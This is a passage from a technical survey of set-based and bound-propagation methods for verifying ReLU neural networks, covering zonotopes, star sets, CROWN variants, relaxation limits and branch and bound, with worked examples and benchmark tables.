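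Shared coefficients also help when a property compares two outputs. Lemesle and colleagues take y0 = 3β0 + 2β1 − 2 and y1 = β0 + 2β1 and ask whether y0 ≤ y1. The output ranges, [−7, 3] and [−3, 3], overlap, so they can't prove the property. The difference y0 − y1 = 2β0 − 2 lies in [−4, 0], which does prove it. PyRAT adds a layer to the end of the network to compute such differences.

Singh and colleagues tested their method, DeepZ, on images of handwritten digits, letting each pixel vary by up to ε. On a network with 88,500 hidden neurons and ε = 0.1, it proved 97% of the properties, in 133 seconds on average. On a network with 34,688 hidden neurons, the proportion fell from 97% at ε = 0.1 to 37% at ε = 0.3, and the average time rose from 5 to 17 seconds. Both networks had been trained to be robust, so ordinary networks of this size may be much harder to certify.

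The times rise with ε because a larger input set makes more neurons unstable, and each unstable neuron adds a generator. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) starts from the same rule and extends zonotopes to global properties. To limit the number of generators, PyRAT can merge some of them, which produces a larger set that contains the old one. The result is still sound but looser.

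### Adding constraints

The parallelogram around an unstable ReLU contains points with y < 0 or y < z, which no ReLU can produce. A constrained zonotope removes them by adding the inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z to the conditions on the coefficients. In the running example this gives [0, 3] directly. The upper bound stays at 3 because of points such as (1, 0), where both neurons receive 1 and should return 1, but the upper line allows each to return 1.5.

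With these constraints, a neuron's range is no longer a simple sum of absolute values. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) identifies the need for linear-programming solvers as a drawback of the tighter sets. Lemesle and colleagues avoid such solvers by attaching a nonnegative multiplier to each constraint. Any choice of these multipliers gives a valid bound, and they use gradient ascent to search for a tight one.

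For example, we can find a lower bound for f by subtracting m·y1 and m·y2 from y1 + y2, for some m between 0 and 1. This can't increase the value, because y1 and y2 are at least zero. The result is (1 − m)(y1 + y2), and its minimum over the unconstrained zonotope is −(1 − m). The bound is therefore −1 for m = 0, −0.5 for m = 0.5 and 0 for m = 1. Stopping the search for m early can make the bound looser, but it remains valid.

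### Star sets

A star set also consists of a centre and generators, but its coefficients can range over any polytope. An affine layer changes only the centre and generators, and intersecting the set with a half-space only adds an inequality on the coefficients. *NNV* (2020) describes exact and approximate algorithms that use stars.

The exact algorithm splits a star in two at every unstable ReLU. One part gets the inequality z ≥ 0 and keeps the neuron's value, and the other gets z ≤ 0 and sets the value to zero. In the running example, this produces four stars, one for each triangle in the previous section, which give the exact range [0, 2]. The method is sound and complete, but the number of stars can double at each unstable neuron. According to *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, the method is often infeasible for very large networks or inputs with many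 dimensions.

The approximate algorithm keeps a single star and encloses each unstable ReLU in the triangle formed by y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and the upper line of the zonotope enclosure. In the running example, it gives [0, 3]. NNV also has a relaxed version that loosens the set further by an adjustable amount to save computation.

### Hybrid zonotopes

A hybrid zonotope represents all the cases in one formula instead of using a separate set for each. Some of its coefficients can take only the values −1 and 1, and a set with k of these binary coefficients is the union of up to 2^k constrained zonotopes. Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks*, build the ReLU graph from two parallelograms. Two neighbouring edges of the first parallelogram, one flat and one rising, form the graph. A binary coefficient moves the second parallelogram so that it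 touches the first along one of these edges, which is the required half of the graph.

A network with n ReLUs needs 4n continuous coefficients, n binary ones and 3n constraints. The running example has 8 continuous coefficients, 2 binary ones and 6 constraints, and the four combinations of binary values correspond to the four triangles. Since the set describes pairs of inputs and outputs, a user can build it once and reuse it for any input set within the original domain. *zonoLAB* (2023), a MATLAB toolbox, builds the set automatically.

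The description grows only linearly with the size of the network, but finding the largest output still requires solving a mixed-integer linear program, which involves searching over the binary coefficients. Lemesle and colleagues conclude that the approach works only on small networks for now.

In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) try to reduce this search by limiting the number of binary coefficients. They rank the unstable ReLUs by the area of a triangle to decide which ones to replace with convex enclosures. If the limit is high enough, the result is exact.

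*Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) constructs sets that give the exact convex hull when the binary coefficients may take any value between −1 and 1. A linear function can then be bounded over such a set without searching over binary values. But the sets can be large; for a network with two inputs and only 20 ReLUs, the resulting constrained zonotope had 2,047 generators and 1,792 constraints.

### Splitting a zonotope by quadrant

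Kopetzki and Günnemann split the set at each layer but approximate the pieces with zonotopes. In the space with one axis for each neuron's input, ReLU is affine on each quadrant because every input has a fixed sign there. A zonotope with u unstable neurons can overlap up to 2^u quadrants. The part in one quadrant is a polytope, usually not a zonotope. Their algorithm RsO encloses that part in a zonotope, and RsU places a zonotope inside it. Both then set the coordinates that are negative in the quadrant to zero and pass all the resulting zonotopes to the next layer.

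RsO obtains its zonotopes by shrinking the original generators. Kopetzki and Günnemann's example has centre (6, 1) and generators (3, 0), (2, 3) and (0, 0.5), so the second coordinate is 1 + 3β2 + 0.5β3 and ranges from −2.5 to 4.5. In the quadrant where this coordinate is positive, β2 must be at least −0.5, even when β3 is at its maximum of 1. RsO therefore keeps only the values of β2 from −0.5 to 1, three quarters of the original range. It multiplies the second generator by 0.75 and moves the centre to (6.5, 1.75). A formula gives these numbers without an optimisation solver.

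The new zonotope contains everything the old one had in that quadrant, but it also extends outside the quadrant, with second coordinates as low as −1. RsO leaves these extra points in the set. In the running example, each coefficient can take any value from −1 to 1 in every quadrant for some value of the other coefficient, so RsO does not shrink either range. The four pieces give outputs of 2β1, β1 + β2, β1 − β2 and 0, and their union is [−2, 2]. The upper bound is exact, but the extra points make the lower bound worse than that of any method above. Intersecting with the interval result [0, 4] would give exactly [0, 2].

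RsU solves a linear program for each quadrant. It chooses a scale factor α_i between 0 and 1 for each generator and a shift δ_i of the centre along that generator, and maximises the sum of the scale factors. The condition |δ_i| ≤ 1 − α_i keeps the new zonotope inside the old one, and further constraints keep it inside the quadrant.

For the top triangle of the running example, where only the first ReLU is on, the solution keeps β1 free and fixes β2 at 1. The result is the top edge of the square, where the output takes every value from 0 to 2, so RsU finds the whole range. But the edge has no area, and Kopetzki and Günnemann want the zonotope with the largest volume. The sum of the scale factors is only a rough substitute for volume.

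The number of pieces can grow exponentially, up to 2^150 for a network with five hidden layers of 30 neurons. Kopetzki and Günnemann therefore add two limits:

- Limit A applies to the pieces from one zonotope at one layer. If there would be more, RsO replaces them all with a single box. With A = 3, the running example's four pieces would become the box [0, 2] × [0, 2], and the output would be [0, 4] again.
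- Limit B applies to the total. Beyond it, RsO keeps the largest zonotopes and merges the rest into a box.

RsU drops the smallest pieces in both cases. Both results remain valid because merging can only enlarge an over-approximation, and dropping pieces can only shrink an under-approximation. On the network with five layers of 30 neurons, raising A led to more certificates, but raising B above 10,000 made no further difference.

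### Results for classifiers and regression models

Kopetzki and Günnemann compared RsO with DeepZ and two related verifiers on small classifiers. RsO certified about as many inputs as the others on boxes and more on zonotopes in which all the features change together. RsU found about as many violations as a strong gradient attack on boxes with equal sides, slightly more on other boxes, and more on those zonotopes.

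The first section described those coupled zonotopes as a model of changing light. But for the image classifiers, Kopetzki and Günnemann first compressed each image to 30 numbers using principal component analysis, which describes an image as a mixture of standard patterns. Adding the same amount to all 30 numbers doesn't brighten the image evenly, so these tests provide little evidence about actual changes in lighting.

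Because the reachable set covers all classes, it can also show which ones are easily confused. On breast tissue data, carcinoma was robust against every other class, while three classes that the data set's creators considered less important to distinguish were not robust against each other. Kopetzki and Günnemann also used the margin between classes to flag unreliable predictions. RsO caught 75.0% of these, compared with 71.4% for the network's own confidence scores, but its accuracy was lower, at 89.5% compared with 90.7%.

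For regression, Kopetzki and Günnemann also tested mixup, which trains a model on blends of pairs of examples. Unlike the penalty for wide outputs described in the first section, mixup seemed to make the models less stable, even though their test errors (0.20 on the abalone data and 0.11 on the airfoil data) were as good as or slightly better than those from ordinary training. A low test error therefore doesn't show that a model's outputs are stable.

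### Four neurons and three days

In the same paper, Kopetzki and Günnemann compared RsO with an exact method, published by Xiang, Tran and Johnson in 2017, that describes sets by half-spaces. The test network classifies iris flowers from four measurements and has one hidden layer of four neurons. For the exact method, they used the implementation by Liu and colleagues, with a bug fix that was needed for correct results but made it slower. The table shows the times for boxes of different sizes around 29 correctly classified flowers.

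| Perturbation ε | RsO: certified | RsO: time | Exact method: certified | Exact method: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 29 | 0.47 ms | 28 | 14.68 ms |
| 0.005 | 29 | 0.46 ms | 28 | 14.56 ms |
| 0.01 | 29 | 0.47 ms | 28 | 14.61 ms |
| 0.02 | 29 | 0.58 ms | unfinished | over 3 days |

The exact method missed one flower in the first three rows because it couldn't solve an optimisation problem.

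Kopetzki and Günnemann suggest that the half-spaces may explain the delay, since applying ReLU to such sets takes exponential time. They conclude that the exact method is infeasible even for small networks and that approximation is necessary. But four neurons have at most 16 activation patterns. With two rival classes, a verifier could check each flower with at most 32 linear programs, each with four variables and twelve inequalities, which a computer can solve in well under a second. The exact method also became more than 600,000 times slower between ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, even if the three days covered all 29 flowers. The number of regions can't explain this slowdown, so the representation or its implementation must be the cause.

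Sets described by half-spaces, or linear inequalities, can be hard to handle. When a ReLU is off, it flattens the set along one axis, and the program must then compute inequalities for the flattened set. One standard procedure combines pairs of the old inequalities, which can turn m inequalities into m²/4. Four such steps can turn 12 inequalities into more than 172 million, nearly all of them redundant.

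Stars avoid this because the inequalities stay attached to the coefficients and flattening only changes the generators. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) notes that stars also avoid converting between half-spaces and corner points. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports that, on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, an exact star method was over 70 times faster on average than the same researchers' polyhedron-based method. Liu and colleagues mention that their algorithm could use stars, but they implemented only the half-space version.

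### Current tools and tighter sets

Current set-based verifiers combine several kinds of sets, usually starting with those that need less computation. In the tool descriptions that Kaulen and colleagues collected in 2025, NNV's developers say that it first looks for a counterexample by simulation. If it finds none, it tries a relaxed star, then a tighter approximation, and finally exact stars where possible. The tool nnenum, from Stony Brook University, also uses stars at several levels of precision. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, passes many zonotopes through the network at once on a graphics processor. It splits both inputs and neurons, and repeatedly narrows the part of the input set that could contain violations.

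Other recent work replaces the linear constraints with quadratic ones. Three conditions describe a ReLU exactly: y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026) combines such conditions in a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem over matrices. It tightens the result by adding narrower bounds on each neuron's range and constraints that link different neurons.

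Even the basic quadratic conditions improve the bound in the running example. Let s = y1 + y2, which is the output, and d = y1 − y2. Adding the two equations y² = yz gives

(s² + d²)/2 = x1·s + x2·d.

On the square, x1·s is at most s, and x2·d is at most (1 + d²)/2. The terms in d cancel, which leaves s² ≤ 2s + 1, so the output is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The single-star and constrained-zonotope methods gave an upper bound of 3.

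## Bounding the output by linear functions of the input

Propagating a set through a network requires describing a whole layer of neurons at once, but a certificate often needs just one number, such as the largest value of one output. The methods in this section start from that quantity and work backwards to the input, keeping only a linear function as they go. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) reports that one such method, α-CROWN, underlies the top two tools in the 2024 and 2025 VNN-COMP competitions.

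### The triangle relaxation

Suppose an unstable ReLU receives z, where z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, and returns y. Its graph runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). The smallest convex set containing this graph is the triangle with those three points as corners. Its sides give three inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The third describes the upper line, which is also the upper side of the parallelogram that a zonotope uses for the same neuron. The triangle has half the parallelogram's area. In the running example, both neurons have l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is z/2 + 1.

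### Backward substitution

CROWN, from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), and DeepPoly, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, introduced, carry out essentially the same calculation. To find an upper bound, it goes as follows:

1. Write the quantity to be bounded as a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs.
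2. Replace each unstable neuron's output by a line. If its coefficient is positive, use the upper line of the triangle. If it is negative, use a lower line αz, where α is any number between 0 and 1. Replace a neuron that is always on by z and one that is always off by 0.
3. Write each z in terms of the previous layer's outputs, which introduces no error.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain.

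For a lower bound, the two lines in step 2 swap roles. Each bound is a linear function a·x + c. On a box with centre x0 in which each coordinate may change by up to ε, its minimum and maximum are a·x0 + c ± ε(|a1| + … + |ad|), so no solver is needed.

For the running example, write z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 for the inputs of the two neurons, and y1 and y2 for their outputs. Both outputs have coefficient +1, so

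f ≤ (z1/2 + 1) + (z2/2 + 1) = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

With α = 0 for both neurons, the lower bound is f ≥ 0. The resulting output range is [0, 3], while the true range is [0, 2].

A different α can give a much looser bound. The usual rule in CROWN sets α to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the two lines. Here u = |l|, so both choices give the same area, and the rule sets α to 1. The lower bound is then z1 + z2 = 2·x1, which has a minimum of −2. This gives the interval [−2, 3], which is wider than the [0, 4] from interval arithmetic.

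The lower lines can affect upper bounds too. Bounding y1 − y2 from above requires a lower line for y2. With α = 0 the bound is 2, which is exact, but with α = 1 it is 3.

### Optimising the slopes

Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a computer can search for values that make the bound tighter. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) does this by gradient ascent, a method now known as α-CROWN. Each step runs the backward substitution, computes how the final bound changes with each α, moves each α in the direction that tightens the bound, and resets any α outside [0, 1] to the nearest endpoint.

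With slopes α1 and α2, the lower bound in the running example is the minimum of (α1 + α2)·x1 + (α1 − α2)·x2, which equals −2·max(α1, α2). CROWN sets both slopes to 1 here, which gives a bound of −2. Lowering both to 0.5 raises the bound to −1, and lowering them to 0 gives the exact value, 0.

A linear program can also use the triangles. It treats every neuron's input and output as a variable, imposes all three inequalities for each unstable neuron, and finds the largest or smallest output. In the running example it gives [0, 3], the same result that the single star in the previous section gave with these triangles.

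A line αz is a weighted average of the two lower sides of the triangle, with weight α on y ≥ z and 1 − α on y ≥ 0. These weights correspond to the multipliers in the dual of the linear program. The best slopes therefore give the same bound as the linear program if both use the same l and u for every neuron, as Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. Xu and colleagues prefer gradient ascent because a backward substitution resembles a training step and runs well on graphics processors, whereas linear-programming solvers are hard to run in parallel on them.

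### Bounds on the hidden neurons

Each triangle depends on l and u, so the verifier has to compute these before it can bound the output. Suppose we feed the running example's output into one more neuron, g = ReLU(f − 3). Since f never exceeds 2, g is always 0. Interval arithmetic places f in [0, 4], so the new neuron appears unstable, with l = −3 and u = 1. Its upper line is f/4, and substituting f ≤ x1 + 2 gives g ≤ 3/4. If we first bound f by backward substitution, we get f ≤ 3. The neuron's input is then at most 0, which proves that g is 0.

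CROWN therefore also runs a backward substitution for the hidden neurons, layer by layer. A faster variant, CROWN-IBP, uses interval bounds for these neurons and gives looser results.

Xu and colleagues point out that α-CROWN can produce tighter bounds than a linear program that takes l and u as fixed, because α-CROWN can also adjust the slopes in the passes that compute l and u. It can't produce tighter bounds than a verifier that solves a separate linear program for every hidden neuron, layer by layer, because narrower ranges only shrink the triangles.

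### The Luna bound propagator

Much of a bound's quality depends on details that the description of α-CROWN leaves open. LeCates and Wu's C++ implementation, Luna, uses different slopes for the lower and upper bounds and for each hidden neuron whose range it computes. Luna optimises only the output bound, so an optimisation step could loosen a hidden neuron's range. LeCates and Wu prevent this by keeping the tightest range found so far.

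Luna was compared with auto_LiRPA, the most widely used implementation, on 11 of the 16 regular benchmark sets from VNN-COMP 2025, with 20 optimisation steps for each tool. On ordinary processors, Luna's average output widths were smaller on five sets, equal on four and slightly larger on two. The differences were mostly small. On the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, for example, the average width was 867 for Luna and 883 for auto_LiRPA. Luna finished 1,974 of the 2,004 instances within five minutes each, and auto_LiRPA finished 1,887.

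Luna's average time was lower on all 11 sets, but much of that advantage comes from its faster start-up. Luna starts in about 0.5 seconds, while auto_LiRPA takes about 4.8 because it has to load Python and its libraries. On ACAS Xu, where the average times were 1.4 and 6.2 seconds, start-up accounts for most of the difference. On five of the sets, the gap is smaller than the difference in start-up time, which suggests that auto_LiRPA's analysis itself was faster there. The largest gain was on image classifiers for the CIFAR-100 data set, where Luna averaged 45 seconds and auto_LiRPA 137. On a graphics processor, both tools finished every instance, and Luna was typically two to three times as fast.

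### The convex relaxation barrier

Better slopes and hidden-neuron bounds can only bring a method closer to the best result that the triangles allow. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier and prove that methods that solve the dual problem can't give tighter bounds. The barrier also applies to CROWN, DeepPoly, DeepZ and α-CROWN.

To measure how far the limit is from the true value, they solved a linear program for every hidden neuron and then for the output. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table shows results for classifiers of handwritten digits with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The robust error is the share of test images whose surrounding box contains a point that the network misclassifies. An exact solver limited to one hour gave a range for the true robust error, and the relaxations gave upper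 bounds on it.

| Training | ε | True robust error | Bound from best linear programs | Bound from fixed slope rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.2–13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.03 | 4.2–5.8% | 10.0% | 13.4% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| For certification | 0.1 | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

For the ordinary network, even the best linear programs leave the bound at least 13 percentage points too high. They remove no more than 40% of the excess left by the fixed rule and require vastly more computation. The barrier matters much less for the network in the last row, which was trained with a relaxation of this kind to make it easier to certify.

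Salman and colleagues also estimated the largest box around each image in which the label stays fixed. For the digit networks trained in the first two ways, the smallest change that an attack found to alter the label was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. They tested only ten images per data set, and part of the gap may exist because the attacks missed smaller changes that would also have succeeded.

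### Constraints that link neurons or inputs

The running example shows why treating the neurons separately loses precision. Each upper line equals its neuron's output only when the neuron receives −2 or 2. The first neuron receives these values at the corners (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and the second at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The two upper lines are therefore never exact at the same input, but the linear program adds them as if they could be.

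Taking the convex hull of both neurons together removes this error. The function x1 + 1 equals f at all four corners of the square. Since f is convex, it can't rise above this function anywhere inside, so

y1 + y2 ≤ x1 + 1 = (z1 + z2)/2 + 1.

The right-hand side is at most 2, which is the exact maximum. The two separate upper lines add up to (z1 + z2)/2 + 2, which is 1 higher than the right-hand side everywhere.

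This improvement requires information about which pairs (z1, z2) can occur. On the square, |z1| + |z2| is at most 2. If a verifier uses only the bounds [−2, 2] on z1 and z2, it has to include the point z1 = z2 = 2, and the joint hull is no tighter than the two triangles.

A method can also get past the barrier while handling one neuron at a time. A triangle uses only the weighted sum z that a neuron receives, but *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) derives inequalities that use the separate inputs to that sum. On the square, x1 is at most 1, so ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2 and ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2. Adding these gives f ≤ 2 again. In the paper's experiments, a fast propagation algorithm with such inequalities outperformed the strongest possible method based on triangles.

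Multi-neuron methods such as kPoly and PRIMA apply joint constraints to groups of neurons. The verifier ERAN combines PRIMA's constraints with sets such as those of DeepPoly. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) counts kPoly and PRIMA among the strongest incomplete verifiers, but they take much more computation than backward substitution. A group of k neurons can have 2^k activation patterns, so groups have to be small in practice.

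### What convex relaxations can express

Even unlimited computation for each layer would not make such a method complete. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved this for a method that computes the exact convex hull of every layer. One of their examples has a first hidden layer with two outputs,

v1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5) and v2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5),

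on the same square as before. The rest of the network computes |v1 − 1| + |v2 − 1|. The pairs (v1, v2) that occur form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two spikes along the axes that end at (2, 0) and (0, 2). The smallest value of the network on these pairs is 1. However, any convex set that contains both spikes also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the value is 0. Constraints on later layers can't remove this point, so the lower bound is at most 0. Multiplying the output weights by a large number makes the error as large as desired.

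Processing several layers together doesn't solve the problem in general. Mao and colleagues show that even if each group contains a fixed share of the layers, for any share below 100%, the error can be arbitrarily large for some networks. They insert identity layers between the two parts of the network until no group covers both parts. They checked their proofs with the proof assistant Lean.

Joint constraints can nevertheless give exact bounds for some functions that triangles can't. The larger of two numbers x1 and x2 between 0 and 1 is x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). The triangle gives ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2, so the upper bound on the output is 1.5. Since x1 and x2 are at most 1, ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2, which gives the exact bound of 1. The version of kPoly that groups only unstable neurons still gives 1.5, because there is only one neuron to group.

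Mao and colleagues cite a result from *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) that no ReLU network computing this maximum has exact triangle bounds, so rewriting the network can't make them exact. With a full convex hull for each layer, however, every continuous piecewise linear function has some network with exact bounds. The proof builds that network by cutting off its output at the true minimum and maximum, which are the values a verifier is trying to find. The result therefore has limited practical value, although Mao and colleagues suggest training networks with multi-neuron relaxations.

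### Semidefinite and quadratic relaxations

Quadratic constraints can involve products of neurons from anywhere in the network, so the barrier described by Salman and colleagues doesn't apply to them. In the previous section, such constraints gave an upper bound of 2.41 for the running example, compared with bounds of 3 from the triangle and 2 from the joint hull.

A semidefinite program can prove that an output never exceeds b by finding suitable nonnegative multipliers for the constraints. It subtracts the weighted constraints from b minus the output and requires the resulting quadratic expression to be nonnegative for all values of its variables. The constraints are nonnegative for every true input and output, so the output can't exceed b. The expression corresponds to a matrix with a row for each input and each neuron, plus one for the constants. An ACAS Xu network has 5 inputs and 300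 neurons, so its matrix has up to 306 rows. Removing the neurons that are always off makes the matrix smaller.

Khalife and colleagues tested three versions on these networks. The basic version describes each ReLU exactly but computes the ranges of the hidden neurons with interval arithmetic. The second adds constraints that link neurons in blocks of up to ten. The third also computes tighter ranges for the hidden neurons by enclosing each layer's outputs in a polytope. The table gives the average width of the first output over the inputs of one standard safety property. The times for the semidefinite versions are the reported solver times per bound, multiplied by ten because each of the five outputs has a lower and an upper bound.

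| Method | Average width | Time per network |
|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite, linked neurons and tighter ranges | 93.1 | 43 min, plus time to compute the ranges |
| Semidefinite, linked neurons | 128.2 | 40 min |
| Semidefinite, basic | 182.2 | 83 s |
| NNV (approximate stars) | 332.0 | 5.9 s |
| α-CROWN | 373.3 | 3.1 s |
| CORA (zonotopes) | 5,241.5 | 0.16 s |

The order is the same for the other four outputs. The tightest method gives intervals about a quarter as wide as α-CROWN's, but takes more than 800 times as long. The basic version may offer a better trade-off between width and running time, since it halves the width of α-CROWN's intervals in under a minute and a half. Khalife and colleagues don't list the true widths, so even the narrowest intervals may be considerably too wide.

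Much of the improvement carries over to α-CROWN, a faster method. When Khalife and colleagues gave it the neuron ranges from the third version, its output widths fell by about a third. The ranges in the sixth hidden layer were on average 62% narrower than those from interval arithmetic. Adding constraints on pairs of neurons narrowed them by 96–98% but required more computation.

Semidefinite bounds aren't always tighter. Khalife and colleagues also tested randomly generated networks that use the smooth function tanh instead of ReLU, for which they had to construct quadratic constraints. α-CROWN's intervals were on average 7.9% narrower than the semidefinite method's with 16 neurons per layer, but wider with 64, by up to 26.6%. On the largest of these networks, with only 384 hidden neurons, the semidefinite method took 378 seconds on a desktop computer and α-CROWN took 22 seconds on a graphics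 processor, so the times aren't directly comparable.

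## Splitting the problem until it is decided

The bounds from the last section prove only that the running example's output is at most 3. A verifier that relies on those bounds alone returns "unknown" when checking whether the output ever exceeds 2.5. A complete verifier settles the question by splitting the problem into cases with tighter bounds. It keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found an input that violates the property.

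### One binary variable for each neuron

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must take whole-number values. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, give the usual encoding of a ReLU network in this form. An unstable ReLU with input z between l and u and output y gets one extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

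y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, and y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a is 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ z, so y equals z and the neuron is on. If a is 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0, so y is 0 and the neuron is off. Neurons that are always on or always off need no binary variable.

If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the program becomes an ordinary linear program. The two upper limits on y are then equal when a = (z − l)/(u − l), and their value there is the upper line of the triangle. The relaxed program is therefore no tighter than the triangle, and its bound for the running example is again 3.

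General-purpose solvers can search over the binary variables, but they are often slow on neural networks. *Beta-CROWN* reports that MIPplanet, a customised solver of this kind, left 68 of 100 properties of a small image classifier undecided after an hour on each. MIPplanet randomly picks which neurons to split.

### Postponing the splits

Reluplex (Katz et al., 2017) and its successor Marabou treat verification as a satisfiability problem. They search for values of all the neurons that satisfy the network's equations but violate the property. If none exist, the property holds.

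Both tools split cases only when necessary. They first ignore the requirement that y = ReLU(z) and use the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, to satisfy the linear constraints alone. If the solution gives some neuron the wrong output, the solver repairs that neuron by changing y or z. The repair may violate another constraint, so the solver repeats the process. It splits a neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case only if it has to keep repairing that neuron.

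Many neurons may never need a split. Suppose we ask whether the running example's output can exceed 4. Neither neuron can return more than 2, so the linear constraints have no solution and the solver stops without splitting either neuron.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound splits more eagerly, but uses much faster bounds. It works as follows:

1. Compute an upper bound on the output for the current case. If it is within the limit, the case is proved.
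2. Otherwise, look for a counterexample. A natural candidate is the input at which the linear bound is largest. If the network's actual output there exceeds the limit, the property is false and the search ends.
3. Choose a neuron or an input coordinate and split the case in two.
4. Repeat these steps for both halves.

The table shows the proof that the running example never exceeds 2.5. Each undecided neuron gets the upper line z/2 + 1.

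| Case | Upper bound on f | Maximum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | x1 + 2 | 3 | undecided |
| First neuron off | (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 | 2 | proved |
| First neuron on | 3·x1/2 + x2/2 + 1 | 3 | undecided |
| First on, second on | 2·x1 | 2 | proved |
| First on, second off | x1 + x2 | 2 | proved |

The candidate counterexamples from the two undecided cases are (1, 0) and (1, 1), but f is only 2 at both points. The three proved cases cover the whole square, which completes the proof. Full enumeration needed four cases, while splitting needs three because a single bound with the first neuron off covers both the left and bottom triangles.

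The method is complete because splitting every unstable neuron leaves only single linear regions. According to *Beta-CROWN*, a verifier usually finishes or runs out of time before it has split every unstable neuron.

### Splitting inputs or splitting neurons

Cutting the square also proves the same result. Splitting at x1 = 0 gives bounds of 1.33 on the left half and 2.67 on the right. Splitting the right half at x1 = 0.5 gives 1.8 and 2.4, so this proof also takes five bounds.

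If we lower the limit to 2, the true maximum, the neuron splits above already prove that the output never exceeds it, but no number of input splits can. Any box with a corner at (1, 1) contains points on both sides of the line x1 = x2, so the second neuron is unstable in that box and its upper line lies above its true output at the corner. The bound approaches 2 as the box shrinks, but always stays above it.

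The advantage of input splitting is that one cut narrows the ranges of many neurons at once. It works well when there are few inputs. Halving each coordinate once gives 32 boxes for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, but 2^784 for an image of 28 × 28 pixels. Zhang and colleagues left ACAS Xu out of their tests of neuron splitting because it needs input splitting. PyRAT splits inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, according to its developers' description in the collection by Kaulen and colleagues.

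### Carrying the splits into the bounds

Splitting on a neuron adds a constraint to each case, such as x1 + x2 ≥ 0. Linear programs can use this constraint directly, but plain backward substitution can't, because it replaces the split neuron with z or 0 and then minimizes or maximizes over the whole box, including inputs outside the case.

Suppose both neurons of the running example are on, so that f = 2·x1. Over the whole square, the lower bound is −2. But the case contains only inputs with z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0, so subtracting nonnegative multiples of z1 and z2 can't increase the value there:

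f ≥ 2·x1 − β1·(x1 + x2) − β2·(x1 − x2).

With β1 = β2 = 1 the right-hand side is 0, the exact minimum. Any nonnegative values give a valid bound, as with the multipliers for constrained zonotopes, and gradient ascent can search for values that tighten it.

*Beta-CROWN* adds such a multiplier for every split neuron during backward substitution and optimises it together with the slopes α. If the ranges of the hidden neurons are fixed, the best multipliers and slopes give the same bound as the linear program with the split constraints. The multipliers can also show that a case is empty. If the input set required x1 ≥ 0.1, the two neurons could not both be off, because z1 + z2 = 2·x1 would be at least 0.2. Larger multipliers would then improve the bound without limit, and the verifier could drop the case. Without the multipliers, it would need a linear-programming solver to detect this.

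The choice of neuron also matters. A rule called BaBSR quickly estimates how much splitting each neuron would improve the bound. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes BaBSR's top few candidates, computes their actual bounds and picks the best. The table compares methods on two small image classifiers, with 100 properties each and a one-hour limit.

| Method | Base: time (s) | Base: branches | Base: timeouts | Deep: time (s) | Deep: branches | Deep: timeouts |
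|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs, BaBSR | 2,368 | 1,021 | 36% | 2,751 | 401 | 39% |
| Fast and Complete (no split constraints) | 695 | 119,523 | 17% | 106 | 2,455 | 1% |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 226 | 509,609 | 6% | 6.1 | 205 | 0% |
| β-CROWN, FSB | 118 | 208,018 | 3% | 5.7 | 41 | 0% |

With the same branching rule on the Base network, the linear programs took about 2.3 seconds per branch and β-CROWN less than half a millisecond. They ran on different machines, and β-CROWN used a graphics processor, but a difference of several thousand times is too large for this to matter much. The branch counts on Base are harder to compare, since a fast method explores more branches before it times out. On Deep, where β-CROWN had no timeouts, FSB cut the number of branches by 80% but saved little time.

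### Cutting planes

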